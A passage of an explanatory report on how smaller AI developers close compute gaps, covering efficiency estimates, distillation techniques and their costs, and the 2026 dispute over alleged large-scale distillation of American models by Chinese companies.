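Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, C is its training compute, and β₀ is a constant. The term δ depends only on the release period and captures progress common to all developers. The term ν is fixed for each developer and captures any lasting advantage, the "secret sauce". The term ε is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

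Dividing an effect by β, estimated at 0.789, and raising 10 to the result converts that effect into an equivalent amount of compute. The shared effect between the first period (up to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024) is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is about 7.5. Matching a given score therefore took about 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older threefold estimate. For the ten major developers alone, the same calculation gives only about 2.2-fold, and the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

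Differences between developers are much larger. The table converts the published coefficients into compute efficiency relative to a group of small developers.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Clearly different from them? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60× | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
| xAI | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | Yes |
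| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2× | No |

The companies at the top of this table don't have the most capable models, which is a reason to doubt that the table mainly measures secret methods. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's advantage. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, so some of its apparent efficiency comes from OpenAI's compute. Developers may also have trained their models with popular tests in mind. Efficiency varied 186-fold between models from the same developer on a mathematics test, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics.

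The group of small developers is also an odd baseline, because many of the models are fine-tuned versions of others. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 of the models are built on 211 base models. A small developer that fine-tuned one of Meta's models would appear in the data with Meta's training compute. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how efficiently small developers train models from scratch.

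#### Compute at the frontier and at a fixed score

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. By their figures, training compute rose about 5,000-fold from the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the share of performance explained by compute rose from 77% to 88%.

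These percentages depend on uncertain compute figures. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and the outside estimate in the data is about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, and still found that compute mattered most. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, matches the 6ND formula with all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion parameters active for each token gives about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

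With the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the fitted value of β, that difference would explain about a quarter of the improvement between them. This is only a rough check, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β. It suggests that the paper understates DeepSeek's efficiency, and that better methods and data can matter a great deal for a developer below the frontier.

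Mertens and colleagues find that efficiency matters more at a fixed score. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer advantages contributed about equally to that drop. When small developers are included, the drop is about 8,000-fold.

The 50-fold figure similarly omits the compute used to train teacher models. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then training what was left to imitate the original on 94 billion tokens. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only that last step, so only a developer that already has a suitable larger model can get the saving. The data also leave out reasoning models and end in March 2025, so they miss most of the spread of reasoning methods after o1.

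### Copying in both directions

Even perfect copying wouldn't necessarily help a small developer catch up with a large one. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies also copy from academic papers and open models, and a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. DeepSeek and Moonshot help their larger competitors as well as universities when they publish their methods.

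Copying a method also takes time after the information arrives. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run lasts about three months, during which the leaders keep improving, and a follower usually needs to run experiments before it can start. Economists have found that companies benefit from one another's research, but the effects they measure seem too small to offset a tenfold difference in compute. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a 10% increase in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. This is only a loose comparison, because market value is a poor proxy for the efficiency of AI training.

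A university or single-server developer that isn't trying to catch up with the leaders loses nothing when those leaders use the same methods, and it may find a delay of six months or a year acceptable.

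## How training on a stronger model's outputs transfers ability

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This usually takes less work than following a copied training recipe, and it takes very little compute if the student is a good downloaded model. However, distillation transfers skill at particular kinds of problem better than it transfers broad knowledge.

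### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary training, the student learns only which token actually came next in some text. In the original form of distillation, it learns to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities. The loss at each position is:

L = −Σ p_T(a) · log p_S(a)

The sum covers every token a in the vocabulary, where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give that token. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. The student then also learns that Sydney is a far more plausible answer than most other words, so each token carries more information than it would in ordinary text, which would show only that Canberra comes next.

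Some developers also raise a setting called temperature, which gives unlikely tokens more weight in both sets of probabilities. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got the best students when they left the probabilities unchanged.

This form requires access to the teacher's probabilities. An open-weight teacher provides them, but a chat service usually returns only text. In the simple version, both models must also split text into the same tokens.

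### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

The other form needs only the teacher's answers. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, throws out bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token:

L = −Σ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. This is the ordinary pre-training loss, applied to text the teacher wrote. Epoch AI notes that "distillation" originally meant only matching the teacher's probabilities, but people now also use the word for training on the teacher's text.

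A worked solution gives the student model much more to imitate than a final answer alone. It can run to thousands of tokens, which show the intermediate steps and how the teacher checks its work or drops a bad approach. The student also learns to write out such steps itself, so it uses more computation on each problem.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained student models of five sizes on each set of answers. On open-ended maths problems, a student with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4 after training on worked reasoning and 39.9 after training on plain answers. Even a student with 14 billion parameters scored 53.6 after training on plain answers.

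Worked reasoning is 5 to 20 times as long as a plain answer, so training on it takes more compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared student models at equal training compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning. Reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, for students with 7 billion parameters or more. Students kept most of the benefit of reasoning when they trained on plain answers first and used reasoning for only the last 25% to 50% of the examples. For a developer with one server, that is probably a better plan than training on reasoning alone.

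Cutting the reasoning short can do more harm than removing it. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks when trained on the full reasoning, 33.6% with the reasoning removed, and 26.8% with each passage of reasoning cut to 250 characters. A student can also learn only from reasoning included in its training data. When the researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, the visible reasoning did not get longer, and the student completed only 24.4% of the tasks.

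### Scoring the student's own attempts

Both forms usually train the student on text it didn't write. When the student solves a problem alone, it may make a mistake the teacher never made, and nothing in its training shows how to recover. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a theoretical result on how such errors build up. If the student errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's examples, its total error over T steps can exceed the teacher's by an amount proportional to εT² in the worst case.

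On-policy distillation deals with this by training on the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token in it:

r = log p_T(yₜ) − log p_S(yₜ)

A positive score means the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and training makes the student more likely to choose it again. A negative score has the opposite effect. The score doesn't identify a better token, so some versions compare several candidates at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's 16 most likely tokens. Either way, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student generated, which makes open-weight teachers especially useful. Those probabilities may also be a poor guide after a mistake the teacher would never have made.

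Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it typically gives one reward for a whole answer, which is far less feedback per attempt than token-by-token scores provide. Alibaba compared the two methods in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), starting from an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a teacher's text. It tested the resulting models on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

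| Further training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 64 attempts | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

On a server with eight similar chips, the distillation would take about nine days and the reinforcement learning about three months. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports replicating the result, also with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning requires. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

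### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known test of distillation for reasoning comes from DeepSeek's 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. The company fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 examples it had prepared while building R1. For each reasoning problem, it sampled several solutions and kept only the correct ones. The paper describes only fine-tuning on written examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, although Epoch AI describes the fine-tuned models as having learned from token probabilities.

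The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' scores as percentages. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
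| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA. Larger students did better on every test, though part of the improvement between 7 and 14 billion parameters may come from a change in base model. DeepSeek built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics and the two largest on general versions.

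DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning and no teacher for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, well below the distilled student of the same size.

### The compute needed for the transfer

DeepSeek's examples average about 5,000 tokens, so the full set has around 4 billion. The 6ND formula gives the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter student on it once:

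6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7×10²⁰ FLOP

Training R1 took an estimated 4×10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as training the student on one pass through the data. DeepSeek made two or three passes, which raises the student's figure to between 1.5×10²¹ and 2.3×10²¹ FLOP. A server with eight H100s could do this much computation in one to three weeks, for roughly $2,000 to $12,000 in rent. Preparing the data took DeepSeek another 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at the price it assumed, and other developers can reuse such data to train many students.

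These small figures exclude the compute Alibaba had already used to pre-train the student. If Qwen2.5-32B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the figure usually given for that family, its pre-training took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly 4,500 times the compute needed for one pass over the distillation data and nearly as much as R1's total. The two models are also closer in size than they seem, because R1, like DeepSeek-V3, activates only 37 billion parameters for each token.

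A developer that downloads Qwen2.5 needs very little extra compute to produce a strong reasoning model. A developer that had to pre-train the student itself would save little or no compute compared with R1 and end up with a weaker model. It could save more with a smaller student. On the same assumption, the 14-billion-parameter model took about 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, but after distillation it scored 12 points below R1 on GPQA. A university or single-server team that relies on distillation therefore depends on other developers for both the student and the teacher.

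### When distillation beats ordinary pre-training

A developer can also use distillation for pre-training itself, with the teacher supplying probabilities for billions or trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied this case with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted this formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + G · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

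L_T is the teacher's loss on ordinary text, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are fitted constants, except G, which depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training:

G = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d·L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

L₀ is the loss that the student would reach without a teacher, and c₀, c₁, d and f are also fitted constants. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises G, because its predictions are harder to imitate. The student improves with the teacher up to a point, after which a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A larger student, or one with more training data, can benefit from a better teacher. The teacher's size affects the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss.

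The teacher also has to process the text, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. A teacher of R1's size performs 74 billion operations per token, while training a 3-billion-parameter student takes 18 billion. A developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for several students, so the teacher has to process the text only once.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation was more efficient than ordinary pre-training only if the student's compute stayed below a threshold, which rises with student size, and the teacher either already existed or would have other uses. Given enough data or compute, ordinary pre-training always caught up. A developer that would have to train a teacher for just one student should pre-train the student directly instead.

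In one respect, this helps small developers more than large ones, because small developers can download teacher models they could not have trained themselves. But the formula predicts loss on English web text and may not apply to reasoning, where a few billion tokens had a large effect.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, looked for similar regularities in reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on maths problems, then used each one to teach students of all five sizes. Teachers generally stopped helping once they were larger than the student. The smallest student scored highest, at 40.8%, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and scored 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

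Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student outperformed it. A developer could therefore run reinforcement learning on a small model, which takes less compute, and then pass the skill to a larger one. The largest student still did better with larger teachers, scoring 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher its own size.

### Very small datasets and other subjects

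Some developers have used far fewer examples than DeepSeek. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites two studies in which about 1,000 well-chosen reasoning examples greatly improved a student model's performance in mathematics. If the examples were as long as DeepSeek's, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly ten minutes on a server with eight H100s.

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. The student probably learned most of its mathematics in pre-training and learned from the examples mainly how to work through problems at length. That would also explain why the gains may not carry over to other subjects, which *NaturalThoughts* describes as a weakness of such small datasets.

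More training data helps, but the gains shrink as the dataset grows. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), increasing the number of examples from 16,500 to 88,900 raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five tests from 71.8% to 79.7%. The last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points.

Boizard and colleagues tested whether training on maths helps or harms other abilities. They trained student models on 300,000 maths problems, then gave them open-ended tasks on general subjects.

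| Student size (parameters) | Trained on plain maths answers | Trained on worked maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 50.8 | 38.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| 7 billion | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| 14 billion | 70.8 | 69.2 |

Both groups trained on the same problems, so the damage came from the reasoning format rather than from specialising in maths. The damage almost disappeared in the largest student. Students with 7 billion parameters or more improved by 7 to 9 points on general multiple-choice questions after training on maths reasoning.

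Training on reasoning about many subjects avoided most of the harm. Worked reasoning on 1.3 million general examples improved open-ended answers for students of every size, but the smallest student got worse at general multiple-choice questions. A small developer can therefore get broader gains by paying for broader data, but it can't tell from a maths score alone whether it has succeeded.

### Limits from student size and knowledge

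Small student models often learn poorly from the strongest teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many teacher-student pairs and found that R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model. Teachers from model families distant from the student's also tended to do worse.

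Part of the reason is that a correct solution may contain steps the student can't follow. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing for this by giving the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish it. A developer could use this test to choose examples that suit its model.

The capacity gap makes access to the best models less important for developers that train small students. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned about as much from a 4-billion-parameter teacher as from a 14-billion-parameter one. A developer with a tenth of frontier compute can train much larger students, which can gain more from a frontier teacher.

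Factual knowledge transfers less well than problem-solving. A student can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning, and a few billion tokens of mostly maths and code contain few such facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it takes to be distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests that rely heavily on recall. In DeepSeek's paper, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 90.0 on MATH-500, not far below the full o1's 96.4, but only 7.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where o1 scored 47.0. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained either model, so this pattern might come from o1-mini's size alone.

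*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a student may also pick up its teacher's particular flaws, and describes the teacher's ability as a ceiling on the student's. Bao and colleagues' results show that students can exceed this ceiling, but the ones that did were larger than their teachers and had more knowledge of their own to draw on. A small student of a frontier model has less knowledge than its teacher.

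### The student's own reinforcement learning

A small student will usually need another source of feedback, such as a program that checks its answers, to surpass its teacher. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its students' training to show what distillation could do alone, and expected adding it to improve them substantially. Alibaba's experiment supports that expectation, since reinforcement learning raised its distilled 8-billion-parameter student's AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6%.

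It matters that distillation comes before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning works poorly on a weak model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on AIME. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3%, but DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%. Distillation gives a small model enough skill to solve some problems, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly treats fine-tuning as preparation for reinforcement learning.

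Epoch AI expects developers with about a tenth of frontier compute to need their own reinforcement learning in addition to training on a stronger model's outputs, particularly for models that must work in many different settings. Reinforcement learning requires both compute and software environments where the model can act and get feedback. Alibaba's run of 17,920 chip-hours would cost about $36,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which many academic groups could afford, but it covered only one small model.

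### Epoch AI's estimate of the overall saving

Epoch AI used the models distilled from R1 to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation saves in reaching a given score. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI sees such a large difference as a reason not to rely on individual tests.

The training data probably explains part of it. Maths and code made up about 92% of the data and other science only about 1%, going by the token counts in DeepSeek's paper. GPQA also requires knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology that a student model must get mostly from pre-training.

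The MATH scores are also close to the maximum. Going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters added only 1.5 points on MATH-500, compared with 13 on GPQA. When scores barely rise with size, a small improvement from distillation looks equivalent to a very large increase in compute. Test questions that leaked into the training data may have added to this effect. DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with test questions, but it acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases and that tests released before 2024 may be affected.

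For a fairer estimate, Epoch AI looked for cases in which a student kept about 95% of its teacher's performance across many kinds of test. The evidence is thin:

- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's mini models run fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller models do much worse on some tests.

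DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, and DistilBERT had far narrower abilities than current models.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. For a single skill such as competition mathematics, the saving can be much larger, and a team with one server can get it by fine-tuning a model someone else has pre-trained.

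## How much distillation explains and whether it can be stopped

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, which would make up for a good part of a tenfold gap in compute. Distillation could therefore be an important reason Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier. American companies and officials have accused several of them of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission. The evidence that these companies collected the models' outputs is fairly strong, but there is little public evidence of how much they gained.

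### The accusations and replies of 2026

The first detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had linked the accounts to each company with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

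| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in early 2026. In April, Helen Toner, the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the evidence of distillation was strong. But she thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so quickly (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

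Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026). In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on tests. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by distilling models including Anthropic's Fable 5. In a sarcastic reply quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public only 15 days before K3. Liu Bin, a Chinese assistant foreign minister, called the complaints about distillation mistaken and counterproductive.

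The American government made its fullest accusation in September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

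Some details are hard to reconcile with the release dates. The agencies list about a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but of these, only the versions of GPT-4 existed when R1 came out in January 2025. All the Claude models on the list are newer, as are GPT-5 and Grok 4. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating. If so, distillation from most of the listed models can't explain the original versions, which made DeepSeek famous.

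ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the advisory. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies around the world use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

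In November, Reuters revealed that American and Chinese officials had already discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to the report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), American officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

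Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

### What is lawful and what breaks a contract

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones. Toner adds that academics often train on the outputs of commercial models, and that people in the field largely accept this as long as the academics aren't building a commercial competitor.

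Using a model's outputs to build a competitor usually breaches the developer's terms of service, which are a contract. OpenAI restricts this use, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. If a company opens accounts under false pretences, that is a further wrong, whatever it does with the outputs.

It is less clear whether any of this is theft. Several of the experts Shen cites rejected the word because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Toner raises the possibility that a developer might use distillation to recreate a competitor's training data. A court could then perhaps treat that data as a trade secret acquired by improper means.

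In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert (2026) objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it confuses an ordinary training technique with abusive ways of getting access. Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, recalls that academics and small open-model developers worried a lot about the terms of service in 2022 and 2023, but no company took action against them. A university that trains on a commercial model's answers may be in breach of contract, but the practical risk has so far been low.

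American companies also train on Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. The Chinese government accused American companies of this practice in July 2026, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). This answers the charge that distillation is illegitimate in general, but not the charge of fraudulent access, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for anyone to download.

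### What the reported volumes could achieve

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax a combined total of about 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Most of those would be MiniMax's, and Epoch AI puts MiniMax's share at perhaps 100 billion.

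Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and he considers a set ten times larger very reasonable. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to fine-tune small models on R1's answers.

He considers the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek negligible. On his assumption, they contain 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens. A similar amount turned Qwen2.5 into a strong reasoning model, so the total is not obviously negligible. But DeepSeek had already built R1 and could produce its own worked reasoning in any quantity, and a dataset that greatly improves a model lacking a skill can do almost nothing for one that already has it.

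Some of the projects Reuters found were much smaller. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

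A strong teacher's answers can suit a student badly, so a company also has to experiment to find out which answers to keep. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that the developers of the best open fine-tuning datasets have struggled to make use of the strongest teachers.

A developer that buys a stronger model's answers is also buying the computation that produced them. This can help a Chinese company that has more money than export controls let it spend on chips, as well as smaller developers anywhere. Lambert's team used millions of chip-hours, from a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits, to generate and process data for Olmo 3, and could never have bought that much hardware. Paying per query also avoids committing years of funding to a cluster.

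This makes the cost of the final training run a poor guide to the resources needed to create a distilled model. The three agencies call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the data they say the company extracted. That criticism would be fair for any model trained on a teacher's outputs, with or without permission, but how much it matters for V3 depends on how much such data contributed to the model.

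### Main reason or one factor among several

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between these two, saying that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

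The three agencies base their stronger claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs. In *Updates, August 2026*, the AI researcher Colin Raffel (2026) is doubtful about the public evidence on both sides, observing that anyone distilling in this way is unlikely to share details and that anyone making an accusation is likely to exaggerate the danger.

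The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more general argument that distillation matters a lot. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data itself. On this view, laggards catch up quickly because they can extract data from a competitor's public service, whereas the competitor's training tricks stay hidden.

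If Patel is right, secret methods can't be the leaders' main advantage, or others would take longer to catch up. But others would also catch up quickly if methods spread easily, and some methods clearly do, as the quick spread of reasoning models showed. Fast catch-up is therefore only weak evidence for distillation in particular.

Developers can also get good data without a stronger model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes Western companies as distilling from people. These companies pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could also hire Chinese experts to do this, but the researcher suspects that they prefer to distil from models because it is much cheaper and less trouble. Zyphra distils from models for the same reason.

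The researcher's main argument is that most of the large improvements in reasoning now come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and makes little use of another model's answers. Examples from another model help the model get started, but DeepSeek showed that it could train a reasoning model without them. A company could also have its model generate many answers, keep the correct ones and train on those, though this takes some extra compute. The researcher concludes that losing access to American models wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese companies.

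That conclusion holds better for large developers than for small ones. DeepSeek managed without a teacher when it used a very large base model, but its early attempts with small ones achieved little. A company with a tenth of frontier compute can probably replace a teacher with more reinforcement learning and paid experts, but a university with a small model needs the teacher much more.

Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows. He expects distillation to help most when a company moves into a new area. One example is the research-level physics in the CritPt test, where American models are far ahead and a first set of worked answers would be valuable. The company would still have to do a great deal of filtering and reinforcement learning afterward.

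#### The case of Kimi K3

The three agencies state that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because it came out too late. Xian put the gap between the two releases at 15 days, but Rusz reports in *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*, a personal blog, that Moonshot counted 37 days.

Both intervals are too short to pre-train a large model, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months, but long enough for fine-tuning, which can take days if the data is ready. So Moonshot's reply rules out Fable 5 as the source of K3's general ability, but Fable 5 could still have helped with fine-tuning. The reply also doesn't cover the older Claude and GPT models on the agencies' list, which Moonshot had much longer to use. One model on that list, gpt-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI released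 for others to build on.

#### How the two positions could both be partly right

Epoch AI calls distillation, or training on stronger models' outputs, the most compelling explanation it examined for how companies with a tenth of the compute could keep up. The several-fold saving from distillation still leaves much of the gap unexplained. If distillation cuts the compute a company needs by a factor of three, it covers just under half of a tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale. A factor of five would cover about 70%. Distillation could therefore be the largest single factor, but the company would still need other efficiency gains to catch up.

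These are guesses about what a developer could save, and the accused companies may have saved less. Lambert, who has built such datasets himself, doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the companies' post-training. Distillation probably gave them a real advantage, particularly in coding and tool use, but the available evidence doesn't prove that it was the main reason for their progress.

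A student model trained further with reinforcement learning isn't limited to what its teacher can do. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of Sonnet's strength to distillation from Opus. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was therefore wrong to conclude that China can "never get ahead" because it distils American models.

### Measures against distillation

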